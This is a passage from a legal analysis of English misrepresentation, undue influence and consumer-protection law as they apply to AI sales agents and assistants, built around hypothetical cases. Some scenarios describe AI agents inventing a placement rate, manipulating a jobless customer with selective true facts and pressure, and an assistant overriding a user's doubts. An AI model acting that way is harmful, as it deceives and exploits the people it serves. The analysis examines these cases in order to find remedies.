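In Case 2, the customer should easily satisfy this element because the agent was on the company's own website. Even if the company had told the agent never to quote placement rates, the customer could not see that instruction and had no reason to suspect it.

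### Whose knowledge counts when a program acts

Some remedies depend on what the seller knew or believed, which makes them hard to apply when the statements came from software. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced a similar problem in Quoine. On 19 April 2017, after a fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, a company called B2C2 sold ether for bitcoin through its trading software in 13 trades at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the traders on the other side were mistaken about the price and that B2C2 must have known it.

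No human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the majority looked at what the programmer knew from when he wrote the software until the contracts were made. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his prices, and whether he was trying to exploit that. The trial judge had found that he chose the extreme prices mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, so the majority let the trades stand.

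Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented, writing that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what a person in the programmer's position would have thought if they had known the circumstances of the trades. He thought anyone would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, so the exchange could have the contracts set aside.

Quoine is a case about mistake, and an English court would not have to follow it in a case about misrepresentation. The majority also relied on B2C2's software being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. A programmer can foresee much of what such software will do. A language model can answer the same question differently on different days, and nobody writes its answers in advance. The trial judge recognised that the law might have to develop for a computer that could be said "to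 have a mind of its own".

One part of the majority's approach does carry over well. They would take into account what the person running the program learned later, if he let it continue in order to profit from the mistake. Suppose the training company's managers learn from complaints that the agent invents placement rates, and leave it running because sales are good. They can hardly claim to be innocent, even if they don't know what it told any particular customer.

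### Fraudulent, negligent and innocent misrepresentation

A misrepresentation is fraudulent if the maker knew it was false, did not believe it, or did not care whether it was true. The taskforce suggests that a person is liable in deceit for a chatbot's statement only if they knew enough about what the chatbot would say and intended others to act on it, or were reckless about its truth. A company meets this test if it tells its chatbot to quote a false rate, but usually not if the chatbot makes one up without the company's knowledge.

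Most AI falsehoods will therefore be negligent or innocent. Section 2(1) of the *Misrepresentation Act 1967* separates the two. Someone who loses money by making a contract after the other party misrepresented something can claim damages as if there had been fraud, unless the other party proves that it "had reasonable ground to believe and did believe", until the contract was made, that what it said was true. The customer doesn't have to show what went wrong inside the system, which helps because they have no access to it.

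If the model made the statement up, a court should look at what the people at the training company who were responsible for what the agent told customers believed, because the defence belongs to the party who made the contract. The relevant belief can't be the model's, and the developer may never have heard of the course.

The Act's defence requires belief in "the facts represented". If the agent invented a 92% placement rate, nobody at the company believed that figure, because nobody had thought about it. On a literal reading, the defence therefore fails, however carefully the company tested its agent. The company would reply that it believed, with good reason, that its agent's answers were accurate. The taskforce's approach gives this reply some support, because it suggests that negligence should depend on careless decisions in design, testing and deployment, not on the output itself. But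 it seems more natural to apply "the facts represented" to the placement rate than to the general quality of the software.

If a court accepted the company's argument, testing would matter a great deal. Useful evidence would include a log of realistic questions about jobs and fees, a comparison of the answers with the company's records, and repeat tests after each change of model. Suppose the agent gave a false placement rate in 5 of 1,000 test conversations. Even that low error rate means about 50 false answers if 10,000 customers ask the question, and the company knows this in advance. It could have avoided the problem by making the agent take the placement rate from a checked document or refuse to give one.

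The company's own files may also count against it. In Howard Marine v Ogden (1978), the owners of two barges overstated how much they could carry, relying on an error in Lloyd's Register, a standard reference work. The owners had shipping documents that gave the correct figure, and a majority of the Court of Appeal held that they had not proved reasonable grounds for believing their figure. A training company whose spreadsheet shows a placement rate of 41% would have similar trouble defending a claim of 92%.

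| | Fraudulent | Negligent, under section 2(1) | Innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's state of mind | Knew it was false or didn't care | Cannot prove a reasonable belief that it was true | Proves a reasonable belief that it was true |
| Effect on the customer's decision | Some real influence is enough, and the court readily presumes it | He normally wouldn't have signed without it | He normally wouldn't have signed without it |
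| Cancellation | Yes, unless barred | Yes, unless barred or replaced by damages | Yes, unless barred or replaced by damages |
| Damages | All loss flowing directly from the contract | The same, unless statutory consumer redress applies | Only in place of cancellation |

The statement doesn't have to be the customer's only reason for signing. He may also have liked the timetable and been worried about his job. Unless the statement was fraudulent, though, he generally has to show that he would not have signed if the agent had not mentioned the 92% figure. It helps if the chat record shows that he asked about jobs before he agreed to pay.

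### "AI can make mistakes"

Many chatbots display a warning that their answers may be wrong. A seller could use the warning to argue that the chatbot wasn't stating facts on the seller's behalf, that the customer didn't rely on what the chatbot said, or that the customer agreed not to hold the seller liable.

The argument about facts has some force where the service only passes on AI output. It is much weaker for an agent that sells the company's courses, because the company wants customers to believe what the agent says. A general warning also doesn't tell the customer which answer is wrong. In May 2026 the Munich Regional Court held that AI summaries in a search engine were the operator's own content (LG München I, 2026). *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the court rejected Google's argument that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. That case concerned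 false claims about publishers rather than a sale, but Air Canada's argument about its correct web page failed for much the same reason.

The argument about reliance conflicts with an old English rule that the opportunity to check a statement is no defence if the customer in fact relied on it. In Redgrave v Hurd (1881), the buyer of a solicitor's practice could have discovered its true income by reading papers the seller offered him. He didn't read them, and the court still let him cancel. It would be different if the customer had read a clear correction before paying. If the order page had said "41% of last year's students found work within six months", he could hardly say he was still relying on 92%.

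The company cannot easily exclude its liability either. Under section 3 of the 1967 Act, a term excluding liability in a contract between businesses has no effect unless the company shows that the term is reasonable. For consumers, section 62 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires contract terms and notices to be fair. A company that uses an AI agent to win sales, keeps the money and puts the whole risk of false answers on the customer would struggle to meet either test. It also cannot exclude liability for its own fraud.

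Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech, old law part 2*, advise businesses to warn users that output may be inaccurate. This is sensible because a prominent warning may make some customers check it, but a warning shouldn't be a company's main defence.

### Getting the money back

The main remedy is rescission, which undoes the contract so that each side gives back what it received. The customer should write to the company as soon as he discovers the truth, say that he is cancelling because of the false statement, and ask for his £4,000 back. Under section 1 of the 1967 Act, he can cancel even if both sides have already performed the contract.

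The customer can lose the right to cancel if he learns the true placement rate and carries on with the course, because a court may find that he has affirmed the contract. It is therefore safer for him to stop logging in once he decides to cancel. A long delay can also lose him the right. Rescission is unavailable if the parties can no longer give back what they received in any meaningful way, or if an innocent third party has since acquired rights in the property. The customer can't return lessons, but a court can usually deal with that by deducting their value from the refund.

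If there was no fraud, section 2(2) lets a court uphold the contract and award damages instead, if that would be fair given the seriousness of the misrepresentation and the loss to each side. A court might do this if the agent said 92% and the true figure was 90%. It can't do so if the customer has already lost the right to rescind, according to Estates Gazette's *Damages in lieu of rescission*. A customer who waits too long after an innocent misrepresentation may therefore get nothing.

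Damages under section 2(1) are useful when rescission is no longer possible. They are meant to put the customer where he would have been without the false statement. If the course was worth £1,500, he would get £2,500, plus other losses from signing up, such as the cost of travel to classes. The courts use the same generous measure as for fraud. *Chapter 9 key facts checklists*, by Poole, Devenney and Shaw-Mellors, describes this as controversial because the seller may only have been careless.

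Section 2(4) removes a consumer's right to damages under the 1967 Act if they have a right to redress for the same conduct under Part 4A of the Consumer Protection from Unfair Trading Regulations 2008. The CMA, the UK's main consumer-protection authority, said in April 2025 that the Part 4A rights continue until a new statutory instrument replaces them. The customer in Case 2 would therefore probably have to claim any damages under consumer law, though he could still rescind. Section 2(1) will matter more to business customers.

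If he paid by credit card, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 may also let him claim against the card company for the training company's misrepresentation, and section 2(5) of the 1967 Act preserves that claim. This helps if the training company has run out of money.

### Case 2 with a false placement rate

Suppose the customer tells the agent that he has been out of work for seven months and asks whether the course leads to a job. The agent answers that 92% of students find work within six months. He says "that settles it" and pays. The true rate is 41%, and the agent made up the 92% figure.

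He should win, because the agent made a false statement of fact, the company had put the agent there to speak to customers, and the chat shows that the answer persuaded him to enter the contract. Nobody at the company meant to mislead him, but that doesn't affect his right to cancel. If he acts promptly, he should get back £4,000, less a deduction for any teaching he has had. The company bears the loss and can try to recover it from whoever supplied the agent.

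### Case 2 with only true statements

Now suppose the agent never mentions a placement rate. It tells the customer about three former students who now earn more than £50,000. It says that local employers have cut clerical jobs like his old one, and that enrolment closes on Friday. Each time he hesitates, it brings up his seven months without work. All of this is true, but the agent leaves out that most students find no job.

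His best argument is that the agent told him a half-truth. A court might well find that the agent had implied the three success stories were typical if it had given them in reply to a question about what share of students found work, or had introduced them as what students "usually" go on to do. But if he never asked and the agent presented them only as three individuals, nothing it said was false. The company had no general duty to volunteer its placement rate, so he has no claim for misrepresentation.

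The main gap in the law of misrepresentation for AI persuasion is that an agent can manipulate a customer using only true statements. A human salesman can also choose his facts, but an AI agent can search far more of them, test which ones affect a particular customer, and continue for as long as the customer stays in the chat. An agent that is better at choosing true statements has less need to lie. A company that trains its agent never to say anything false could therefore remove most of its liability for misrepresentation without making the agent any less manipulative.

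In *AI-enabled manipulative techniques*, Faraoni asks whether contracts that people sign because of AI manipulation are valid in England and Wales, and whether they should be. This contract is valid as far as misrepresentation goes. To cancel it, the customer would have to show that the agent abused his trust or that the sales method broke consumer law.

### Why Case 3 fails against the supplier

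The assistant may have made several false statements to the user in Case 3, for instance that demand for her product was growing quickly. But the supplier neither made nor authorised them.

She can't avoid this by calling the problem a mistake. The majority in Quoine considered almost exactly her situation, in which B tells A a falsehood that leads A to accept an offer from C, who had no part in it and didn't know. They held that the falsehood would not undo the contract between A and C. Her mistake was about whether her business would succeed, not about the terms on which she was buying stock.

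The rule is harsh on her but fair to the supplier, which could not have protected itself against a conversation it never saw. If the supplier had to take the stock back, any business could have to give refunds because of what an unrelated AI system had told its customers.

The answer could change if the supplier had a part in what the assistant said. If the supplier had given the assistant a false product description to pass on to shoppers, the false statement would be the supplier's own. If the supplier had paid the assistant's operator to recommend its stock, she could argue that the assistant was speaking on the supplier's behalf, although a commission alone might not prove that. She should ask both companies whether they had any commercial arrangement. If they didn't, she would have to seek the money from the operator. Cancelling a contract with the operator would not recover the £4,000,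 because she bought nothing from it except perhaps a subscription.

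## Cancelling a transaction because the AI exploited the user's trust

A customer whom an AI agent manipulated using only true statements can't cancel the transaction for misrepresentation, but may be able to cancel it for undue influence. In equity, a body of rules that English judges developed to supplement the common law, undue influence means pressure or abuse of trust that makes a transaction voidable, so the victim can choose to undo it. Consumer legislation defines the phrase differently, so a letter of claim should specify which definition the customer is relying on.

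The leading case is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), in which the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided eight appeals about wives who had mortgaged their homes to cover their husbands' business debts. Lord Nicholls, whose speech all the other judges supported, said that a court has to look at how the person came to intend the transaction. If someone produced that intention by unacceptable means, the transaction can't stand. The claimant doesn't have to show that anyone told a lie.

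### Actual and presumed influence

Some claimants can prove the pressure directly, which lawyers call actual undue influence. *A Contract Law Perspective on Manipulative Persuasive Technology* (Faraoni, 2024) gives examples from the cases, including harassment, moral blackmail and threats to abandon someone. A companion app (a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner) might come close to this if it told a lonely user that it would leave her unless she paid for an upgrade.

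Influence can also work without visible pressure. In Allcard v Skinner (1887), a woman joined a religious sisterhood, promised to obey its superior, and gave her almost everything she owned. Lord Justice Cotton explained that in such cases the court acts on grounds of public policy, to stop people abusing the influence a relationship gives them, and does not need to find a wrongful act. The woman still lost because she waited about six years after leaving the sisterhood to sue for her property.

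Lawyers call this presumed undue influence. Under the House of Lords ruling, a claimant will normally win if she proves two facts and the other side has no good answer. The first is that she placed trust and confidence in the other party, typically over her financial affairs, or that the other party had gained a similar hold over her. The second is that the transaction calls for explanation because ordinary motives don't account for it.

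Without the requirement that the transaction call for explanation, the rule would cover far too much. Lord Nicholls thought it would be absurd to presume that undue influence caused every Christmas present from a child to a parent. Whether a £4,000 purchase calls for explanation depends on the buyer. It is unremarkable if she has £200,000 and is buying a new kitchen she needs, but very odd if she has £4,500 and is buying a lifetime subscription to a chatbot.

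Once the claimant proves that the other side had influence over her and that the transaction calls for explanation, the other side must produce evidence that she decided freely. The worse the transaction was for her, the more convincing that evidence must be. For a few relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient, the law treats the influence as proved, so she only has to prove that the transaction calls for explanation. At the end of the trial, the court weighs all the evidence and decides whether she has proved undue influence.

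Independent advice can defeat the claim. An outside adviser who explains the transaction clearly will usually make the claimant understand it. But a person can fully understand a large gift and still make it under someone's influence, so the court has to decide whether the advice freed her from that influence. A general recommendation at the bottom of a chat to consult a professional is not advice about her transaction. If she showed her plan to an accountant but the assistant then talked her out of his objections, his advice would do little to help the defendant.

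Judges have disagreed about whether the defendant must have behaved badly. Lord Nicholls said that undue influence means someone has misused their influence, and according to a textbook summary from Oxford University Press, judges in recent cases have based the doctrine more on the defendant's wrongdoing than on the claimant's defective consent. But in Hammond v Osborn (2002), the Court of Appeal set aside gifts of nearly £300,000 from an elderly man to a neighbour who had helped look after him, and said that blameless conduct would not be a defence. This helps users in AI cases, where it may be impossible to show that anyone at the company intended to exploit them.

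The claimant doesn't always have to prove that she would have refused without the influence. Judges treat actual undue influence as a type of fraud, and in UCB v Williams (2002) the Court of Appeal held that a wife could rely on her husband's wrongdoing even if she would have signed anyway, because he had still deprived her of a free choice.

### Can the trusted party be an AI system?

*The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions* (Paterson and Bant, 2026) points out that courts have generally applied undue influence to dealings between humans. An AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it. The user has to argue that the law should treat the company running the system as the party she trusted.

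The best support for this argument is that the test is open-ended. The House of Lords refused to list the relationships that can qualify, and said that trust, reliance, dependence and vulnerability may all be relevant. Someone who has used an assistant for a year may have told it about her debts and her marriage, and may consult it before every large purchase. Companies encourage this reliance. The website of the companion app Replika, as quoted by the American consumer group Public Citizen, describes the app as "Always on your side". Jurcys warns in *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* that these chatbots' human-like features can lead to over-trust and unhealthy dependency.

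Two scholars go further and argue that the company can owe the user fiduciary duties, the strict duties of loyalty that a trustee or solicitor owes. Lange (2026) writes in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that these duties arise when one party undertakes to act in another's interest and the other reasonably relies on it. A developer can give that undertaking by designing an assistant that seems attentive and concerned for the user. The undertaking is stronger if the product is meant for support or sensitive advice, invites personal disclosure, and is designed for long use. Lange thinks even a general-purpose assistant meets all three conditions if someone uses it for months, gives it custom instructions and trusts it with personal information.

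Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, places the duty on the deployer and argues that courts should look at how the deployer marketed the system, how the system presented itself in conversation and how users relied on it. He distinguishes systems that a company sells as advisers or therapists from systems that users credit with an authority the system never claimed. He also argues that deployers should not be able to disclaim the duty in standard terms of service, and that common-law courts could recognise it now, without legislation.

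A user who claims undue influence doesn't have to prove that the company was a fiduciary. Husbands aren't normally their wives' fiduciaries, but a wife can still show that she trusted her husband with the family's money and that he abused that trust. A court could likewise find that a user trusted a company's assistant enough to raise the presumption of undue influence, without deciding that the company owed the user every duty of a trustee. Marco Rizzi and Natalie Skead, writing about Australian law in the Journal of Equity, see a similar risk in contracts that algorithms help to form, because people rely on algorithms that seem trustworthy and may then fail to decide independently.

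Faraoni argues that undue influence does not cover AI manipulation. He gives three main reasons:

- People can't have a relationship of trust with a system whose influence they don't notice.
- The relationships the courts have recognised are between humans, and the influence comes from the relationship itself. An AI system can get its influence from data about the person.
- The doctrine protects people only when the transaction calls for explanation, and much manipulation leads to ordinary purchases at ordinary prices.

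His first two reasons fit hidden targeting better than assistants. In one of his examples, a company that sells sleeping pills learns from a man's smartwatch and browsing that he sleeps badly and worries about his baby, and then arranges the news and adverts he sees until he buys. The man has no relationship with that system. The user in Case 3 knew she was talking to an assistant, and she told it about her hopes and doubts herself.

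The point about ordinary purchases is harder to answer. Suppose a companion app persuades 10,000 users to spend £40 each on virtual gifts. The company receives £400,000, but hardly any of the users made a purchase that calls for explanation.

The company could also argue that the user trusted the assistant and never thought about the company. This seems a weak defence, because the company designed the assistant, chose how it would behave and offered it to the public under its own name. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reasoned similarly about chatbots on business websites.

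The company's better defence is that it gained nothing. Lord Nicholls described abuse of trust as one party preferring its own interests, and the company in Case 3 earned nothing from the stock. The user could reply that the company gains from her subscription or from advertising. Goutbeek (2026), in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, discusses OpenAI's decision in January 2026 to introduce adverts on ChatGPT. An assistant that carries adverts may earn more the longer people talk to it, but keeping a user interested is very different from taking her £4,000.

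### When the trusted company is also the seller

These objections are much weaker if the company that gained the user's trust also sold the product. Case 2 as it stands is still difficult. The customer talked to the training company's agent only while he was considering the course, and he knew it was there to sell. The purchase also may not call for explanation, since many people who are out of work pay for training.

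Suppose instead that the company had offered him a free AI careers coach. Over four months he told it about his debts and his fear of letting his family down, and followed its advice on several job applications. It then advised him to spend £4,000, most of his savings, on the company's own course, which was worth £1,500. He would have good evidence that he trusted the coach with decisions about his work and money, and the price would call for explanation. The company would have to show that he decided freely, for example by proving that he had discussed the course with an independent careers adviser. If it couldn't, he could cancel the purchase and recover the £4,000, less the value of any lessons he had taken.

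### The rule for lenders

Often one person exerts the influence and another benefits from the contract. Under equity's traditional rule, the contract stood unless the party who benefited knew about the wrongdoing. For example, a bank that accepted a wife's guarantee of her husband's debts would rarely know what he had said to her at home.

The House of Lords changed this for guarantees in Barclays Bank v O'Brien (1994). A lender could now lose its security if it ought to have known that someone had obtained the guarantee improperly. Certain facts put the lender "on inquiry", which means it has to make sure that the guarantor understands the risk, though it doesn't have to inquire into anything. In 2001, the House of Lords held that a lender is on inquiry whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts, and extended this to all guarantees where the relationship between guarantor and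 debtor is not commercial.

The lender must then take these steps:

1. Contact the wife directly, tell her that it needs written confirmation from a solicitor acting for her, and explain that she won't be able to dispute the guarantee later.
2. Ask her to choose a solicitor, who may also be her husband's, and wait for her reply.
3. Send the solicitor the relevant financial information, including the purpose and terms of the loan and what the husband already owes. If he won't consent to this, the transaction can't go ahead.
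4. Tell the solicitor about any suspicion that her husband has misled or pressured her.
5. Obtain the solicitor's written confirmation that he has advised her.

The solicitor should meet the wife without her husband, explain in plain language that she could lose her home, and make clear that the decision is hers. The solicitor can't normally veto it. If the solicitor advises her badly, she can sue, but the bank usually keeps its security unless it knew or should have realised that she hadn't received proper advice. A bank that skips these steps is treated as knowing about any undue influence by the debtor, and the guarantor can have the guarantee set aside.

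In *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025), the UK Supreme Court applied the rule to a loan that was only partly for someone else's debts. Catherine Waller-Edwards was emotionally vulnerable when she began a relationship with Mr Bishop, who persuaded her to exchange her mortgage-free home and savings for a property he was building. In 2013 the couple remortgaged it for £384,000. The bank knew that £39,500 of this, about 10%, would pay off his car loan and credit card. It thought the rest was for an existing mortgage and a property the couple would let out.

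The trial judge found that Mr Bishop had unduly influenced her, but three courts held that the bank was not on inquiry because this was joint borrowing. The Court of Appeal considered what the loan as a whole was mainly for. The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach and held that a lender is on inquiry if, from what it can see, more than a trivial part of a non-commercial joint loan will pay off one borrower's own debts. Lady Simler preferred a clear test because lenders can apply it easily, and because the risk of undue influence over the £39,500 was the same whether or not the couple also borrowed money together.

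This rule won't help most people who borrow on an AI system's advice. If the user in Case 3 had taken out a £4,000 loan to buy her stock, the lender would have seen someone borrowing for her own business. She would not have been taking on anyone else's debt, so nothing about the loan would have put the lender on inquiry.

### Why the supplier in Case 3 keeps the money

The user in Case 3 has to prove undue influence before it matters what the supplier knew, and her claim may fail at that step. She used the assistant for several weeks, which is a short time to build up the kind of trust the law requires. New businesses routinely buy stock, so a £4,000 order may not call for explanation unless it was wildly out of proportion to her plans or means. Lord Nicholls also allowed for some natural exaggeration when a husband talks up his business to his wife. But the assistant went beyond a single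 exaggeration by answering each of her doubts with more enthusiasm.

Even if she proves undue influence, the supplier should keep the money. The House of Lords stressed that the O'Brien rule concerned guarantees, where one person takes on a liability and usually gets nothing in return. The supplier gave her £4,000 of stock in an ordinary sale. The traditional rule therefore applies, and she can cancel only if the supplier had notice of what the assistant did or the assistant was the supplier's agent.

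An AI assistant doesn't become a supplier's agent just by sending it customers. The House of Lords rejected a similar argument about solicitors, holding that a solicitor who advises a wife at a bank's request isn't the bank's agent when he does so, because the bank has no control over his advice. A supplier that merely lets AI assistants list its products has no control over their conversations either. The result would be different if the supplier had appointed the assistant to sell for it and told it how to deal with hesitant customers.

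A recipient who gave nothing in exchange has a weaker claim to keep the money than the supplier, which provided goods in return. If the assistant had persuaded the user to give £4,000 to a charity, and she could prove undue influence, the charity might have to return the gift even though it knew nothing about the conversation.

### What would count as notice to a shop

More shops will receive orders through AI assistants, so they need to know when an order should make them suspicious. The use of an assistant can't be enough by itself to put a shop on inquiry. A wife's guarantee puts a bank on inquiry because it gives her no obvious benefit and because such guarantees carry a substantial risk of abuse. An order for goods at the normal price has neither feature, and a shop can't tell from the order whether the assistant spent weeks persuading the customer or only filled in the form.

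A shop might have notice if it learned something more specific. For example, the customer might email saying she can't afford the stock but her assistant insists the business will succeed. Or she might cancel an order twice, and each time the assistant might place it again with a note saying it has reassured her. A shop that received the whole conversation with the order would be more likely to have notice than one that received only a delivery address, at least if a member of staff had read the conversation.

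It isn't clear that a court would hold a shop responsible for what it ought to have realised but didn't actually know. Lord Nicholls supported a wider principle, but he was discussing lenders and guarantees. He also said that the test should be simple and that banks shouldn't have to investigate private relationships. Both points count against making a shop read customers' chats for signs of manipulation.

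A shop with grounds for concern could borrow from the steps for lenders by contacting the customer outside the assistant's chat, stating the total price and the refund terms, and asking her to confirm the order herself. This costs very little. It would give her a chance to reconsider and give the shop a record that she had that chance, though it wouldn't prove that she was free of the assistant's influence.

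### Unconscionable bargains

Equity can also set aside an unconscionable bargain, where one party exploits another's serious weakness to obtain an oppressive deal, even if there was no relationship of trust between them. Faraoni gives the example of Clark v Malpas (1862), in which an ill, elderly man hastily sold his property for far too little, without independent advice. The stronger party must have behaved in a morally culpable way, and the terms must be bad enough to shock the court, so unequal bargaining power alone isn't enough.

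An AI agent that detects a customer's fears and plays on them might satisfy the requirement of exploitation, if a court attributed the agent's conduct to the company. The terms are a bigger problem, because the course in Case 2 was real, and even if it was overpriced, a court may see the purchase as an ordinary bad bargain. In Case 3, the supplier did not exploit anyone.

Australian law has a similar doctrine. Bigwood, Ridge and Paterson (2025), in *The Amadio Principle Four Decades On*, describe it as applying when one party unfairly uses a special disadvantage that it knows the other has. This knowledge is hard to prove when software finds the weakness and no employee reads the chat. Cheong and Zou (2025), in *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting*, think statute offers a better solution, and point to an Australian provision that lets courts consider a "system of conduct". That approach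 seems better suited to AI sales agents, because a claimant could rely on how the company had set up its agent to treat customers in general.

### What cancelling cannot recover

A user who proves undue influence can rescind the contract. As with misrepresentation, she can lose this right by waiting too long or by affirming the contract once she is free of the influence.

Cancelling the transaction works well against a company that sold something to its own user, because that company has the user's money. It does very little against a developer or deployer that only gave advice. For example, if the user in Case 3 had paid £20 a month for the assistant for three months, cancelling the subscription could return at most £60.

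Undue influence doesn't in itself give the user a right to damages for the £4,000. In Mahoney v Purnell (1996), a judge ordered a man who had bought his father-in-law's shares in a company to compensate him, because the company was in liquidation and returning the shares would have been pointless. Unlike the son-in-law, who had received the shares, the company behind the assistant never received the £4,000 or the stock, so the user would need a different kind of claim to make it pay for her loss.

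## Using consumer-protection law against the business that deployed the AI

The customer in Case 2 can also rely on consumer law, which covers how the training company sold him the course. He doesn't have to prove a false statement or a relationship of trust. Since 6 April 2025, Part 4 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* has banned unfair commercial practices, replacing most of the Consumer Protection from Unfair Trading Regulations 2008. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a business that breaks these rules. Customers can bring their own claims for only some breaches, under a part of the 2008 Regulations that is still in force.

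### What the Act forbids

A commercial practice is anything a trader does in connection with promoting or supplying a product. A CMA technical note from April 2025 explains that a single act can count as one, so one conversation with one customer can break the law.

| Unfair practice | What it covers | Example | Can the customer claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading action | False information, or a presentation that deceives even though each fact is true | The agent invents a placement rate | Yes |
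| Misleading omission | Leaving out, hiding or delaying information that customers need | A free "careers coach" doesn't reveal that its job is to sell courses | No |
| Aggressive practice | Harassment, coercion or undue influence | The agent mentions a customer's debts whenever he hesitates | Yes |
| Lack of professional diligence | Falling short of the skill and care that people can reasonably expect | The company never tests what its agent tells customers | No |

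Each of these is unfair only if it is likely to make the average consumer take a decision about a product that they would not otherwise have taken.

The rule on misleading actions covers some cases that the law of misrepresentation does not. In the version of Case 2 where every statement is true, the customer can still argue that the overall presentation made the three successful former students look typical.

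The Act also defines undue influence separately from equity. A business uses undue influence by "exploiting a position of power in relation to a consumer" to apply pressure that "significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision". A court must consider factors including the nature and timing of the practice, any threats, and whether the practice exploits a vulnerability.

This definition can cover an ordinary purchase at an ordinary price, because the consumer doesn't have to show that the transaction calls for explanation. According to the CMA's note, courts also no longer have to consider how serious the consumer's misfortune was, or whether the trader knew it might affect their decision. This helps the consumer when software finds the weakness and no employee reads the chat.

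The customer may have more trouble showing "position of power" and "pressure". The company would say he could close the chat whenever he liked. He would reply that the agent had far more information about the course than he did, had information about his fears, and could keep trying new approaches. His argument is fairly strong if the agent brought up his seven months without work each time he hesitated. It is weaker if the agent only flattered him, because telling someone he is bound to succeed doesn't obviously put pressure on him. No English court appears to have applied this definition to an AI system.

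### The average consumer and a pitch written for one person

The average consumer is a hypothetical person who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. This standard works well for an advert that a million people see, but less well for a pitch that an AI agent writes for one man, because a message about letting his children down might persuade him and have no effect on most other people.

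The Act deals with part of this problem. If a business aims a practice at a particular group, the test uses the average member of that group, and a similar rule covers groups that are especially vulnerable to the practice. According to the CMA's note, people can now count as vulnerable because of "the circumstances they are in", as well as their age, health or credulity, and the group no longer has to be clearly identifiable. The customer in Case 2 can therefore ask the court to consider how the agent would affect an average person who has been out of work for months.

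It is unclear how narrow the group can be. If the customer also defines it by his debts, his children and his fear of disappointing them, he may be its only member. The argument for a narrow group is that the agent chose its pitch because of those facts, so it would be odd to judge the pitch by its effect on people who would never have received it. But businesses need to know in advance what they may say, and they can't plan for every private fear. A reasonable compromise would be to define the group by facts that the agent used and that many people share, such as recent unemployment. The customer should mark the messages in his chat record where the agent used those facts.

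### Who is responsible for the agent

In its guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published on 9 March 2026, the CMA tells businesses they are responsible for an AI agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if someone else designed or provided it. The training company therefore can't answer a complaint by blaming its software supplier.

The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* supports the guidance, which isn't itself law. The Act defines a trader to include a business that acts through another person. It would make little sense if a business could avoid the rules by using software instead.

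The CMA expects businesses to test their agents before launch, have people check them regularly, and fix problems quickly, especially if an agent deals with many customers or vulnerable ones. A business should also tell customers they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions. The customer in Case 2 can use these expectations to decide what to ask for, including test results, earlier complaints, and the dates on which the company changed the agent's instructions.

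The CMA discusses manipulation more directly in a research paper from the same day, *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026). It warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" of its user. If a business optimises its agent for sales or engagement, the agent may steer people towards products that are more profitable but suit them less, and personalisation may make this harder to notice. The CMA thinks it is likely to be unlawful if an agent "steers, pressures or misleads consumers" in ways that harm their economic interests. However, the paper covers possible risks and has no data on how often agents manipulate people.

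One of its examples is an agent that manages a consumer's shopping and finances but has hidden incentives to recommend certain products. The CMA suggests that the business train such an agent to disclose these incentives, make it ask for confirmation before high-risk actions, and keep detailed logs.

### Fines and compensation orders

Before April 2025, only a court could decide that a business had used an unfair commercial practice. The CMA can now decide this itself, although the business can appeal to the High Court. The CMA can also fine the business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and order it to compensate customers.

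Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, reports that the CMA had opened 20 investigations under its new powers by October 2026. Since April, it had settled seven cases, imposed fines of more than £11.8 million, and ordered redress of more than £2.3 million. Customers receive only the redress, so they got less than £1 for every £5 in fines.

Many of these cases are about how businesses display prices. In July the CMA began investigating what Microsoft told subscribers about changes to Microsoft 365, including the addition of its AI assistant Copilot. That case is about how a company sold an AI product, and none of the investigations Cochrane describes is about manipulation by an AI agent.

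The CMA has also put pressure on companies before they launch AI products. Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the UK on 24 November 2026. The CMA (2026) said it had discussed the launch with Meta for several weeks, and Meta had made its terms fairer to consumers. The CMA also said terms should not surprise customers about who is responsible if something goes wrong.

Public enforcement is most useful when many people each lose a small amount. Hardly any of the companion app's 10,000 users would sue over £40. Wiggin, a law firm, notes that England and Wales have no general way for groups of consumers to bring private claims efficiently, although the Law Commission is looking at whether to introduce consumer class actions. But the CMA chooses its own cases, so the customer in Case 2 can report the training company but can't make the CMA recover his £4,000.

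### The customer's own claim

A customer's private rights are in Part 4A of *The Consumer Protection from Unfair Trading Regulations 2008*. The official version still included Part 4A in May 2026, and the government does not appear to have replaced it by early December. Customers should check that it still applies before they bring a claim.

The Chartered Trading Standards Institute explains the conditions in Business Companion's *Protection from unfair trading (consumers' rights of redress)*:

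1. The consumer made a contract with a trader, or paid a trader for a product.
2. The trader used a misleading action or an aggressive practice, as the 2024 Act defines them.
3. The practice was a significant factor in the consumer's decision.

The third condition is easier to meet than the usual test for negligent misrepresentation, because the customer doesn't have to prove that he wouldn't have signed without the practice. He still has to show that the practice was likely to change the average consumer's decision.

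A customer can't claim for a misleading omission or a lack of professional diligence. TLT's *Beyond the DMCC* reports that the government decided in January 2024 not to extend private claims to these breaches, though the Act lets ministers do so later. The customer in Case 2 should therefore say that the agent made three unusual success stories look typical, which is a complaint about a misleading action. If he instead says that the company didn't tell him most students find no job, he is complaining about an omission and has no claim.

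### Case 2 in pounds

Suppose the customer proves that the agent misled him. He has paid £4,000 for the course and another £120 to travel to classes.

| Remedy | What he gets | What happens to the course |
|---|---|---|
| Unwinding the contract | £4,000 | He gives it up |
| 25% discount, if the practice was more than minor | £1,000 | He keeps it |
| 50% discount, if it was significant | £2,000 | He keeps it |
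| 75% discount, if it was serious | £3,000 | He keeps it |
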